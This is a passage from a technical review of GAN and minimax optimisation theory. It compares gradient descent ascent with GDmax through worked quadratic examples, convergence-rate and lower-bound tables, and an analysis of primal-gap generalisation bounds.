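If the regularisation comes from the interaction between the networks, an algorithm in which each player anticipates the other's step should do better. Schäfer and Anandkumar introduced one such algorithm, competitive gradient descent, in 2019. At each iteration, it builds a local model of the game that includes the product term between the two players' steps, then moves both players to that model's equilibrium.

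Schäfer and colleagues compared an adaptive version of competitive gradient descent with Adam on CIFAR-10, using a network architecture designed for WGAN-GP. They tried the original and Wasserstein losses, each with no explicit regularisation, a penalty on the size of the discriminator's weights, a gradient penalty, or spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can amplify its input. Competitive gradient descent with the Wasserstein loss and no explicit regularisation achieved the highest inception score. The Fréchet inception distance results were consistent with this.

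The method still needed regularisation in some cases. With the original loss, it behaved erratically when the weight penalty was absent or very small. It also requires an approximate matrix inversion at every step. On the Wasserstein loss, it was considerably slower than Adam with spectral normalisation, measured by the number of gradient computations and products that take similar compute.

#### Whether explicit regularisation can do the same work

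Defenders of best-response training can reply, as Arjovsky and colleagues do in arguing for the Wasserstein critic, that a limit on the discriminator's slope already stops it from exploiting invisible flaws. The objection about Euclidean distance only partly answers this, because the limit can keep the gradient informative without matching human vision exactly. Among the many discriminators that satisfy the limit, gradient-based training may still favour those that respond to visible features. Explicit regularisation could then keep training stable, and the network's architecture could determine which images count as similar, even with many discriminator steps per generator step.

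The CIFAR-10 comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because it varies the optimiser but includes no run that trains the discriminator close to its optimum. The nearest case is Adam with the gradient penalty, which took five discriminator steps per generator step. Competitive gradient descent may also have done better because it handles the rotation between the players more effectively, which would improve training whatever the source of image quality. Farnia and Ozdaglar did vary the number of steps and found a larger gap between training and test risk with 100 discriminator steps than with one, but they also raised the discriminator's learning rate fivefold.

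Joint training may regularise too weakly on its own. Huang and colleagues trained both networks together on stacked digits and still needed two explicit gradient penalties to keep training stable.

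## How fast the discriminator must move for convergence, and what each scheme costs

The convergence theorem of Lin and colleagues sets the step-size ratio τ at almost 2,000 when κ is only 10, but Farnia and Ozdaglar, and Schäfer and colleagues, want the two networks to learn at similar speeds. How serious this conflict is depends on how small τ can be before GDA stops converging. A game with one parameter per player can be solved exactly and gives much of the answer.

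### A quadratic game

Let

f(w, θ) = −(a/2)w² + bwθ − (μ/2)θ², with a = b = 0.5 and μ = 0.05.

This objective is strongly concave in θ but curves downwards in w. If θ stayed fixed, the generator could lower f without limit by moving w away from zero. A well-trained discriminator prevents this because its best response, θ = bw/μ = 10w, gives Φ(w) = 2.25w², which the generator minimises at w = 0.

One iteration of GDA is

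wₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηa)wₜ − ηbθₜ and θₜ₊₁ = (1 − τημ)θₜ + τηbwₜ.

This multiplies the pair (w, θ) by the same 2 × 2 matrix every time. For the ratios of 1 and 20 used below, the pair spirals around the origin, and the average factor by which its distance changes per iteration is the square root of the matrix's determinant,

1 + η(a − τμ) + τη²(b² − aμ).

When η is small, the last term is negligible, so under GDA the pair spirals inwards only if τμ > a, which here means τ > a/μ = 10. The generator's downward curvature a drives the pair outwards, and the discriminator's curvature μ, multiplied by its relative speed τ, damps the motion.

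With a generator step size of 0.05 and equal speeds (τ = 1), the distance grows by about 1.1% per iteration and doubles roughly every 61 iterations. At τ = 20, the distance is multiplied by 0.993 per iteration, so a tenfold reduction takes 333 iterations. Φ has curvature 4.5, so each generator step of exact GDmax multiplies w by 1 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.775, and a tenfold reduction takes about nine steps.

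Each of those nine steps also requires many discriminator steps. An ascent step of size 1, which GDA uses at τ = 20, brings the discriminator only 5% closer to its best response, so cutting the inner error tenfold takes 45 steps. If each inner loop starts from the previous discriminator, 45 ascent steps per generator step multiply the error by 0.766 per iteration. This is slightly better than exact GDmax because the discriminator lags behind the shrinking w and so pushes it slightly harder than the best response would. Reducing that error tenfold then takes about 400 gradients. GDA at τ = 20 takes 670 if the two players' gradients are counted separately, but 333 if one backward pass supplies both, so which method needs fewer gradients depends on how they are counted.

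Neither method is well tuned in that comparison. The ascent step size in the table is fixed at 1, the players' gradients are counted separately, and every inner loop starts from the previous discriminator.

| Scheme | Generator step size | Error multiplied per iteration by | Gradients for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA, τ = 20 | 0.05 | 0.993 | 670 |
| GDA, τ = 380 | 0.0026 | 0.976 | 190 |
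| 45 ascent steps per generator step | 0.05 | 0.766 | 400 |
| 18 ascent steps per generator step | 0.05 | 0.638 | 97 |
| 45 ascent steps per generator step | 0.22 | 0.33 | 96 |

The best versions of GDA and the multi-step rule move the discriminator at similar speeds relative to the generator. Taking 18 ascent steps of size 1 for each generator step of 0.05 gives a ratio of 360, almost the same as the best ratio for GDA. GDA still computes about twice as many gradients, because it computes a generator gradient along with every discriminator gradient, but this difference disappears if one pass supplies both. The much more conservative step sizes in Lin and colleagues' theorem give τ of about 4,900 for this game, and a tenfold reduction then takes about 2,000 iterations.

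### The ratio that convergence requires

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, proved that the threshold in this game is the worst case near a solution. They let ℓ bound each block of second derivatives separately, which makes κ exactly 10 in the example. In their hard case, which is the same game with a = b = ℓ, GDA fails to converge for any τ up to κ, whatever the generator's step size. If τ is at least 2κ and the discriminator's step size is 1/(4ℓ), GDA always converges from a starting point close enough to the solution.

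The theorem requires f to be strictly concave in θ and Φ to be strictly convex in w at the solution. Near such a point f is almost quadratic, so GDA again amounts to repeated multiplication by a matrix, and Li and colleagues bound that matrix's eigenvalues. Since f may have any shape further away, the theorem can apply to neural-network discriminators, but it doesn't show that training ever gets close enough to the solution.

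The convergence rate depends on how flat Φ is. Let κ_w be the larger of 1 and ℓ divided by the smallest curvature of Φ at the solution. Each iteration multiplies the error by about 1 − c/(τκ_w) for some constant c, and on some problems the error shrinks no faster than this, up to the value of c. With τ = 2κ, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of κκ_w log(1/ε) iterations, about as many as gradient descent on Φ. With τ of order κ², it takes about κ times as many. In the quadratic game Φ is steep, so the discriminator limits the speed and a ratio of 380 converges faster than a ratio of 20. When Φ is flat, the generator's step size limits the speed, and a ratio near 2κ converges faster.

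The threshold a/μ also suggests why equal step sizes can work. It equals κ only when f curves downwards in w as strongly as smoothness permits. If f is convex in w near the solution, a is zero or negative, and GDA on a quadratic game like this one converges for any τ when the steps are small. Li and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with simultaneous updates and step-size ratios of 1, 10 and 100, which they set by shrinking the generator's step size. Training converged fastest, and to the lowest Wasserstein distance, at a ratio of 1. They didn't measure the curvatures, so the experiment doesn't show that a small value of a was the reason.

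#### Between κ and κ²

Lin and colleagues proved that when f is strongly concave in θ, a ratio of order κ² is enough for convergence from any starting point. A ratio above κ is necessary. Nobody appears to have proved that a ratio of order κ is enough from any starting point, or found a strongly concave problem on which it fails. Li and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The same gap appears in the number of iterations. *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves that GDA with Lin and colleagues' step sizes needs order κ²/ε² iterations in the worst case, so a better analysis of those step sizes can't improve the bound. For arbitrary step sizes, it proves only that order κ/ε² iterations are necessary.

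Their lower bound uses the quadratic game again, with b chosen so that Φ is almost flat. Suppose Φ has curvature c and starts Δ above its minimum. Its squared gradient at the start is then 2cΔ, so if c is slightly above ε²/(2Δ), the starting generator is not quite ε-stationary. Gradient descent needs about 1/(ηc) steps to shrink the gradient by a fixed fraction, and with this c that is of order Δ/(ηε²). Convergence requires τ > κ, and the discriminator's step size can't be much larger than 1/ℓ, so η is at most of order 1/(κℓ). The number of steps is therefore at least of order κℓΔ/ε².

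Mahdavinia and colleagues also tuned GDA by grid search on the small Wasserstein GAN that Lin and colleagues used, for which κ is at least 500. The best step size was 0.05 for both players, which supports the view that the worst-case step-size ratio is often unnecessary. However, they chose the step sizes by how fast the gradient of f fell, and GDA settled sooner than the adaptive methods but at a higher Wasserstein distance.

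For discriminators that satisfy only the PL condition, the larger ratio, of order κ², is now known to be necessary. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that if τ is below a small constant times κ², there is a game in which the gradient of Φ stays large at every iteration. In that game Φ(w) = ½‖w‖² up to scaling, which is easy to minimise, yet the generator circles the minimum forever. The part of the discriminator that determines the generator's gradient is always the best response to the generator's position a quarter-turn earlier, so the gradient pushes the generator along the circle instead of towards the centre.

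Ordinary concave curvature would damp this motion, but Ha adds discriminator parameters that cancel the damping while preserving the PL condition. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to strongly concave problems. Ratios well above κ² also slow the generator down, so order κ² is the best fixed ratio under the PL condition. The theorem assumes that the step sizes never increase during training, so it leaves open whether a less regular schedule could do better.

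No single value of τ is safe for every problem. In the quadratic game, any fixed τ fails once μ is below a/τ. For any finite τ, *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) constructs games in which GDA is attracted to a point that isn't an equilibrium.

### What alternating updates change

In the quadratic game, letting the generator use the discriminator that has just moved changes the determinant to

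(1 + ηa)(1 − τημ).

The term τη²b², which arises in simultaneous updates because each player's step uses the other's out-of-date position, is absent here. At τ = 20 and η = 0.05, the factor per iteration falls from 0.993 to 0.987, which roughly halves the number of iterations. For small steps, though, τ must still exceed a/μ.

The benefit is larger when f is also strongly convex in w. If the first term of the game is changed to +(μ/2)w² and the step sizes are equal, the squared factor per iteration for simultaneous GDA is (1 − ημ)² + η²b². The second term limits η to small values, and the best choice, about 0.2, reduces the error by only 0.5% per iteration. The squared factor for alternating GDA has only the first term, and η = 1 reduces the error by 5% per iteration. A tenfold reduction in error therefore takes about 45 iterations with alternating GDA and 460 with simultaneous GDA.

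*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) states that simultaneous GDA with constant positive step sizes in general needs order κ² log(1/ε) iterations on strongly convex, strongly concave problems. Guodong Zhang and others proved in 2022 that alternating updates lower this to order κ log(1/ε) near the solution. Lee, Cho and Yun proved in 2024 that alternating updates are also faster from an arbitrary starting point. *Negative Stepsizes* shows that simultaneous updates can also reach order κ log(1/ε) by sometimes taking steps backwards.

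These results assume a convex generator problem. For a nonconvex generator and a PL discriminator, Ha's lower bound of order κ²/ε² applies to both update orders, so alternation can improve only the constant. Alternation is still worth using because it requires no extra gradients.

### The cost of each scheme

The table shows how many exact gradient evaluations each method needs to find an ε-stationary generator, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last row is the lower bound for any method that uses only gradients.

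| Method | Structure | Strongly concave | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDmax with plain inner ascent | nested | κ²/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |
| Two-timescale GDA | single loop | κ²/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |
| Smoothed GDA | single loop | κ/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Best nested proximal methods | nested | √κ/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Damped extragradient method (2026) | single loop | √κ/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Lower bound | | √κ/ε² | 1/ε³ |

The concave column follows from the strongly concave one. If the discriminator's parameters lie within a distance R of zero, subtracting a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² from a concave objective changes Φ by at most μR²/2. A change of order ε²/ℓ is too small to affect whether a generator is roughly ε-stationary, so μ can be of order ε²/(ℓR²). The penalised problem then has κ of order 1/ε², and substituting this into each strongly concave entry gives the concave entry beside it.

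#### Why GDmax and two-timescale GDA cost almost the same

Under strong concavity, two-timescale GDA takes generator steps about κ times shorter than those of GDmax, but it takes only one ascent step per generator step, while GDmax takes about κ log(1/ε). Ignoring the logarithmic factor, both methods therefore take about κ ascent steps to move the generator the length of one GDmax step.

The logarithm arises because each inner loop may start anywhere in Θ, whereas in two-timescale GDA the discriminator keeps its progress from one iteration to the next. Doan reports the same logarithmic difference for PL discriminators in continuous time.

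Nested methods can also carry progress from one subproblem to the next. Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) designed such a method, Tracked-FOAM, in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. It passes on the full state of its inner solver, including the momentum, so each inner loop only has to reduce its error by a fixed fraction, and the logarithm disappears. The difference between GDmax and two-timescale GDA therefore depends mostly on what state each method keeps between updates, and it gives little reason to prefer either.

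#### What no gradient method can improve

The √κ/ε² lower bound for strongly concave problems dates from 2021. In January 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no lower bound specific to concave problems, but three papers supplied one in September and October 2026. In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) proved that methods need on the order of 1/ε³ gradients if they start at zero and change a parameter only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it, as GDA and its relatives do. Pan and colleagues extended this to every deterministic method that uses only function values and gradients.

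Zhang, Xu and So (2026) proved a similar lower bound in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* and found a single-loop method that attains it. The method takes a trial step, then uses the gradients there for the real step, as in extragradient. It also adds momentum for the discriminator and pulls the generator towards a slowly moving centre, as in smoothed GDA. Each iteration needs at most three gradient evaluations. So the best worst-case rate doesn't require a nested loop, although neither ordinary GDA nor GDmax attains it.

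All these lower bounds use objectives built as chains. Every parameter starts at zero, and each gradient evaluation lets the algorithm move at most one new parameter in the chain away from zero. The gradient of Φ stays large until the last generator parameter has moved. The chain contains order ℓΔ/ε² generator parameters, and the algorithm must work through an inner chain of discriminator parameters between each one and the next. Longer inner chains weaken the discriminator's curvature, so the curvature assumption limits their length to order √κ under strong concavity and order 1/ε under plain concavity. Multiplying the number of generator parameters by the length of an inner chain gives the entries in the last row of the table.

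Wu and colleagues needed a new construction for the concave bound because weakening the curvature in the older examples can push the best response outside the permitted set Θ. They rescaled the chain so that the best response stays inside Θ.

Under the PL condition the inner chain can have length κ. Pan and Li (2026) used this in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization* to prove that order κ/ε² gradients are necessary. Smoothed GDA needs the same order, so it is optimal up to a constant for discriminators that satisfy the PL condition, while plain GDA is worse by a factor of κ. The best nested methods get their √κ from acceleration, which gives no such gain under the PL condition.

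Pan and colleagues showed that, in the concave case, order 1/ε^2.5 gradient evaluations are necessary and sufficient to reach the weaker target of a pair (w, θ) at which both players' gradients are small.

Wu and colleagues proved that finding an ε-stationary generator with noisy gradients requires order 1/ε⁶ evaluations in the concave case. An existing method attains this, while GDmax and two-timescale GDA have bounds of order 1/ε⁸. *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* (Song and Xu, 2026) shows that the 1/ε⁶ term remains even for methods that reduce noise by combining gradients of the same sample at different points.

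### Why more critic steps don't make the Dirac-GAN converge

The Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss, f = wθ, has no curvature in either player. Suppose the critic takes k ascent steps of size h before each generator step. While θ stays within its limits, the determinant for any game of this quadratic form is

(1 + ηa)(1 − hμ)^k.

In the earlier example the determinant is 1.025 × 0.95^k, so every extra ascent step adds damping. In the Dirac-GAN a and μ are both zero, so the determinant is 1 for every k. If ηkh is less than 4, the pair moves around a fixed ellipse and never approaches the solution. Mescheder and colleagues proved more generally in 2018 that Wasserstein GANs with a fixed, finite number of critic steps don't always converge, and that the usual gradient penalty doesn't change this.

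Extra critic steps narrow the ellipse, as a larger τ does. With η = h = 0.1, five critic steps reduce the generator's swing to 45% of the critic's, and twenty reduce it to about 22%. This is consistent with the theorems for concave discriminators, which guarantee a generator within a chosen accuracy ε only if the step sizes or the number of inner steps depend on ε. Using k = 5, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, can therefore keep the generator closer to the solution without making training converge.

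### Discriminators that are not concave

Every entry in the cost table assumes a concave discriminator problem. Besides the NP-hardness result mentioned in the opening section, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding an approximate local min-max point of a smooth nonconvex-nonconcave objective is PPAD-complete, even in settings where one is sure to exist. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Computer scientists expect that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an ε-stationary point in order 1/ε² steps, even when the function is nonconvex.

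Their proof uses constraints that link the two players' parameters, which GAN training doesn't have, so it is weaker evidence about GANs than the general statement suggests. Ha cites a 2026 paper on quadratic polynomials by Bernasconi and others as showing that even approximate stationary points can be hard to find.

These are worst-case results, and extra structure can still make a nonconcave problem tractable. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, give a method that finds an approximate stationary point in order 1/ε² iterations. When the parameters are unconstrained, it is enough that the matrix of second derivatives in θ stays safely invertible near every point where the discriminator's gradient is small, and that a further condition keeps the iterates in a bounded region. ReLU discriminators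 generally violate the invertibility condition because the objective is flat in some directions. For example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's function unchanged.

The guarantee is also weaker than ε-stationarity of Φ. Dong and colleagues don't require the discriminator's stationary points to be local maxima, so their method may stop at a discriminator that a little more training would improve. The generator's gradient could then be close to zero because the discriminator is poor, even though the generated samples are far from the data.

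## Two ways to measure how well a trained generator generalises

The convergence rates above describe how fast a method minimises r_S, the primal function of the training set. The bounds that favour simultaneous updates limit r(w) − r_S(w), the amount by which a generator does worse on the true distribution than in training. Ozdaglar and colleagues argue that this difference can be small, or even negative, for a poor generator. They propose subtracting from each function its minimum over all generators and comparing the resulting primal gaps.

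### Where the training minimum enters

Let w* be the generator with the lowest population primal risk. What one finally wants to know about a trained generator w is its excess risk, r(w) − r(w*), which is the population primal gap. It is the sum of three differences:

- the generalisation error of the primal risk, r(w) − r_S(w)
- the training error, r_S(w) − min r_S, which is the empirical primal gap
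- the primal min error, min r_S − r(w*)

Training reduces the training error, and the stability bounds limit the generalisation error of the primal risk. These two results together guarantee a good generator only if the primal min error isn't large and positive.

In ordinary minimisation, the primal min error is never positive on average. For the fixed parameter w*, r_S(w*) is an average of n losses, so its expected value is r(w*). The minimum of r_S can't exceed r_S(w*), so on average it is at most r(w*). Adversarial training has the same property because it reduces to minimising an ordinary loss.

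A GAN's discriminator scores all the samples together, and it adapts to the training set too. Let θ* be the best response to w* on the true distribution. The best discriminator on the training set does at least as well there as θ* does, so

r_S(w*) ≥ r_S(w*, θ*),

and the right-hand side has expected value r(w*). The expected value of r_S(w*) is therefore at least r(w*), and usually higher. Fitting the generator to the sample lowers the training minimum, while fitting the discriminator to it raises the minimum. When the discriminator's effect is the larger one, the primal min error is positive.

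Lei and colleagues had already defined the population primal gap in 2021, calling it the "excess primal population risk", and bounded it in some settings. Ozdaglar and colleagues added a comparison between the population gap and the empirical one, and argued that this comparison should replace r(w) − r_S(w).

They also reject the primal-dual risk, which is the primal risk of w minus the lowest value that any generator could reach against the trained discriminator. It is zero only at a saddle point, which nonconvex games often lack. In the quadratic game of the previous section, the generator can lower f without limit against any fixed discriminator, so the primal-dual risk is infinite even at the solution.

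### An example with one parameter per player

Ozdaglar and colleagues' main example is

f(w, θ; z) = ½w² − w(1 − zθ + θ²/(2n²)), with w between 0 and 1.

Each sample z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, cut off far from zero. The discriminator's parameter θ can lie anywhere between −λn and λn, for some large λ.

On the true distribution z averages to zero, so θ = 0 is optimal for the discriminator. The population primal risk is r(w) = ½w² − w, which has its minimum of −½ at w = 1.

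On a training set, let s be the sum of the n samples. It has approximately a standard normal distribution, whatever n is. The average sample is s/n, the discriminator's best response is θ = ns, and this response raises the objective by ws²/2. Hence

r_S(w) = ½w² − w(1 − s²/2),

with its minimum at w_S = 1 − s²/2, or at 0 if that number is negative.

Suppose the samples sum to 1. The training minimum is then at w_S = ½, where r_S = −1/8 and r = −3/8. The generalisation error of the primal risk is −¼, so by the older measure this generator does better on the true distribution than in training. But its excess risk is −3/8 + ½ = 1/8. The difference between the two measures is the primal min error, −1/8 + ½ = 3/8, and none of these values depends on n.

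For other samples the excess risk is s⁴/8 when s² is below 2, and ½ otherwise. Its average over a standard normal s is about 0.135, the sum of an average generalisation error of −0.101 and an average primal min error of 0.236. Ozdaglar and colleagues give only a lower bound of 0.02 for the excess risk. In their proof they derive 0.005 at one step and substitute 0.05 at the next, but the bound is still correct because the exact average is above 0.02.

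The error doesn't shrink as n grows because the problem in the example changes with n. The discriminator's curvature is w/n², which falls as the data set grows. In a fixed problem, with a curvature of μw and noise of variance σ², the discriminator's gain from fitting the noise would be of order σ²/(μn), which would vanish as n grows. The example is therefore relevant to GANs only if the discriminator is large enough to keep fitting the noise in larger data sets.

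### What the two update rules do on it

GDmax trains the discriminator to θ = ns from any w above zero. The generator's gradient is then w − (1 − s²/2), so a step of size 1 moves w exactly to w_S.

GDA with both step sizes equal to 1 starts at w = θ = 0. The generator's gradient there is −1, so the first step moves w to 1, the population optimum. The discriminator's gradient is proportional to w, so θ stays at 0 during this step. Ozdaglar and colleagues conclude that GDA generalises better than GDmax on this problem. However, their pseudocode for GDmax updates the generator before the first maximisation, so if GDmax starts from the same point, it also moves to w = 1 first and reaches w_S only at its second step.

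GDA doesn't stay at w = 1 either. Each further iteration closes a fraction w/n² of the distance between θ and its best response ns, and the generator adjusts to the new θ. With s = 1, the generator after t iterations is close to

w = e^(t/n²) / (2e^(t/n²) − 1).

The table shows the run for n = 1,000, where the best response is θ = 1,000.

| GDA iterations | θ | w | Excess population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
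| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.0000005 |
| 100,000 | 91 | 0.913 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 525 | 0.613 | 0.075 |
| 3,000,000 | 840 | 0.513 | 0.119 |
| Limit (GDmax solution) | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

GDA's advantage in this example therefore comes from stopping early. At w = 1 the training primal function still has slope ½, so by the standards of the convergence theorems GDA has not yet solved the training problem. Once it has, its excess risk is the same as GDmax's. Making the discriminator's step size τ times larger, or taking τ ascent steps per generator step, shortens the drift to about n²/τ iterations.

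An explicit limit on the discriminator's size also protects the generator, even without simultaneous updates. If θ must stay between −10 and 10, GDmax settles at w ≈ 0.99 when n = 1,000 and s = 1, and the excess risk falls to about 0.00005. The protection comes from keeping the discriminator small, which the limit does however long training lasts.

### Real and generated samples that never overlap

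A second example is closer to a real GAN. The generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, at w*, and the training set consists of n real images and n fixed noise vectors. Ozdaglar and colleagues use a result of Arora and others (2017) on random samples in d dimensions to show that, if n² is small compared with e^d, the real and generated samples are almost certainly more than 0.6 apart for generators within distance 0.5 of w*.

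An unrestricted discriminator can then separate them perfectly, which brings r_S to 0 under the original GAN loss. On the true distribution, r(w*) is −log 4, so the primal min error is about 1.39.

This proves that the two minima differ, but not that training returns a poor generator. The same discriminator separates the samples perfectly for every generator in the neighbourhood, including the perfect generator w*, so r_S is 0 at all of them and they all minimise the training objective. Which one training finds depends on where it starts and on how the discriminator behaves before it separates the samples perfectly.

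A shift that raises r_S equally for every generator is harmless, because it doesn't change which generator is best. In the one-parameter example the shift is ws²/2, which grows with w and so moves the minimum away from w = 1. Because the primal gap subtracts each minimum, it correctly cancels a uniform shift but not one that varies with w. The older measure changes by the full amount of the shift in either case.

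Comparing the gradients of r and r_S also removes uniform shifts. For nonconvex-strongly-concave problems, *Towards Sharper Risk Bounds for Minimax Problems* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Zhang and others that bounds the difference between these gradients at order √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters. This measure suits nonconvex training, which can guarantee only a nearly stationary generator. It would also reveal the problem in the one-parameter example, where the two gradients differ by s²/2 at every w. But the bound holds for all generators at once, whichever algorithm produced them, so it can't separate GDA from GDmax, and it is of little use for networks with more parameters than training samples.

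### A bound on the primal gap

For an objective that is concave in θ, suppose that replacing one training sample moves each player's parameters by at most ε on average. Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the population and empirical primal gaps is at most

2C_p√(Lℓε) + Lε + 4L*C_e/√n.

Together, the two terms with ε bound the generalisation error of the primal risk, as derived in the earlier section on stability. The term with √n bounds the primal min error. L* measures how fast f can change with θ at the generator w*.

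C_p and C_e are called capacities. For each generator, consider the distance from zero to the closest best-response discriminator on the true distribution. C_p is the largest of these distances over all generators. C_e is the same quantity on training data, with the maximum also taken over all possible training sets. C_e can be much larger than C_p, because a discriminator may need large weights to fit differences that exist only in the sample.

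The proof of the √n term uses early stopping. The discriminator starts from zero and takes k ascent steps against w* on the training set. Replacing one sample moves the resulting discriminator by at most 2kL*/(nℓ), so on average its training value exceeds its population value by at most 2kL*²/(nℓ). Its training value also falls short of the maximum by at most ℓC_e²/k. More steps reduce this shortfall but let the discriminator fit more noise. The best k is proportional to √n and makes the two bounds sum to about 2.8L*C_e/√n, which Ozdaglar and colleagues round up to 4L*C_e/√n.

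In the one-parameter example, the population best response is always 0, so C_p = 0, while C_e is of order n. L* is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so the primal min error term doesn't shrink as n grows. This agrees with the exact calculation, although the bound is of order log n and the true average is only 0.236. By rescaling the example to keep C_e and L* fixed, Ozdaglar and colleagues also show that no general bound can improve on the 1/√n rate by more than logarithmic factors.

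Later work adopted the measure. *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm* (2023) uses the primal gap for nonconvex problems, and so do Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Generalization for Distributed SGDA*. They study GDA on m machines with n samples each, and assume that the objective is μ-strongly concave in θ. Their bound is

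G√(1 + κ²)ε + 4G²/(μmn),

where G is the Lipschitz constant of f and ε now measures only how far the generator moves.

On a single machine, the term that doesn't depend on stability is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, because the best response on the sample differs from the best response on the population by about G/(μ√n), and near the maximum the objective changes only with the square of that distance. This improvement requires μ to stay fixed as the data set grows. In the one-parameter example, μ falls as 1/n², which cancels the improvement.

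### The theorem comparing GDA with GDmax

To compare the algorithms, Ozdaglar and colleagues use the set of discriminators that each one visits during its T iterations. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, all of them lie in a set Θ_A that contains every point within C_p of zero. Restricting the discriminator to Θ_A would not have changed such a run, so one can analyse the algorithm as if Θ_A were the whole permitted set. For an objective between −1 and 1, the expected excess risk is then at most the sum of

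- the generalisation error of the primal risk for the restricted algorithm
- an assumed bound on its training error after T iterations
- 4L*C_e(Θ_A)/√n, where the capacity counts only discriminators in Θ_A
- δ

GDmax uses the discriminator's best responses to the training set, so its capacity is close to the full C_e. For GDA with step sizes of at most c/t, the discriminator's distance from zero after T iterations is at most T^(cℓ)L₀/ℓ, where L₀ bounds the gradient at the start. If this distance lies between C_p and C_e, GDA has a smaller capacity term than GDmax.

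#### A discriminator linear in many features

Ozdaglar and colleagues apply this to a GAN whose discriminator is v·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a vector of fixed features and training adjusts v and b. There are more features than samples, and the discriminator's scores are meant to stay between 0 and 1. At w* the real and generated distributions are identical, so the best discriminator on the true distribution has v = 0 and b = ½, which makes C_p about ½.

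On the training set, the discriminator can output 1 on each of the n real samples and 0 on each of the n generated ones. Even with the best choice of b, this requires v·φ(x) to equal ½ on the real samples and −½ on the generated ones, so the vector of these 2n values has length √(n/2). Ozdaglar and colleagues scale the features so that the matrix mapping v to these values can't stretch it by more than a constant factor. The norm of v must therefore be at least of order √n.

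When C_e is of order √n, the capacity term for GDmax is at least of constant order, and more data doesn't reduce it. For GDA, the term falls as 1/√n as long as the discriminator's norm stays bounded. This is a plausible account of how an overparameterised discriminator fits a training set, but it compares upper bounds, and a large bound for GDmax doesn't imply a large error. Here r_S is again flat near w*, so GDmax could return a good or a bad generator.

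Ozdaglar and colleagues also measured the discriminator's norm in a small GAN trained on MNIST with Adam. They took ten discriminator steps per generator step to imitate GDmax, and the norm grew much larger than with one step. This fits the account, although a discriminator that takes ten times as many steps would probably move further from its starting point anyway.

#### An error in the example against GDmax

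For the generalisation error of the primal risk, Ozdaglar and colleagues have a bound for GDA but none for GDmax that vanishes as n grows. They support this contrast with another one-parameter problem,

f(w, θ; z) = (w/n² − z)θ − θ²/(2n),

where z is 1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability. They state that GDmax has a generalisation error of ½ for every n. With the penalty as printed, the training minimum is at w = ns, its population risk is s²/(2n), and the average error is 1/(2n), which vanishes as the data set grows. The stated ½ requires a penalty of θ²/(2n²), which also matches their formulas for r and r_S. The NeurIPS version repeats the misprint.

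Even with the corrected penalty, the example doesn't show that GDA does better. The paper's general bound for GDA contains L, ℓ and C_p, which in this problem are of order 1/√n, 1/n² and n^1.5. With these values, the bound exceeds 1 and grows with n. GDA's actual behaviour again depends on when it stops. With both step sizes equal to 1, the generator has barely moved after n iterations, so its population risk is close to zero, the lowest possible value. The generator then approaches the same solution as GDmax over order n² iterations, overshooting it on the way. After about 3.6n² iterations, its average population risk is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for GDmax.

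#### What the comparison assumes about training

The theorem assumes that both algorithms minimise the training objective at known rates. For a nonconvex generator, this is much stronger than the convergence theorems justify, because they guarantee only a nearly stationary generator, not one close to the global minimum. GDA with equal step sizes may not reach even a nearly stationary generator.

The assumption also conflicts with the step sizes that keep GDA's discriminator small. Steps of size c/t add up to only about c log T over T iterations, so neither network's parameters can move far. In the first one-parameter example, GDA with steps of 1/t would need roughly e^(n²) iterations to fit the noise. The generator is unaffected there because its first step happens to reach w = 1, but the same schedule would hold back a generator that needed a long training run.

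GDA therefore benefits only if T is large enough to train the generator and small enough to keep the discriminator from fitting the sample. The theorem doesn't show that such a T exists for a GAN, or how to find it.

### When to stop

Lei and colleagues do derive stopping times when the objective f is convex in w and strongly concave in θ. They run stochastic GDA for order n steps of size about 1/√n, using one sample per step, which amounts to a fixed number of passes through the data. The average of the generators then has expected excess risk of order κ/√n.

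The analysis also covers some nonconvex generators trained by alternating GDA with shrinking step sizes. The objective must be strongly concave in θ, and the training objective must satisfy the PL condition for both players. The training error then falls as 1/T, while the bound on the generalisation error grows as T^(cℓ/(cℓ+1))/n. The two balance after order n^a steps, where a = (cℓ + 1)/(2cℓ + 1) lies between ½ and 1, and the excess risk is of order n^(−a). The constants depend on curvatures that are unknown for real GANs, so in practice one would have to choose the stopping time with held-out data.

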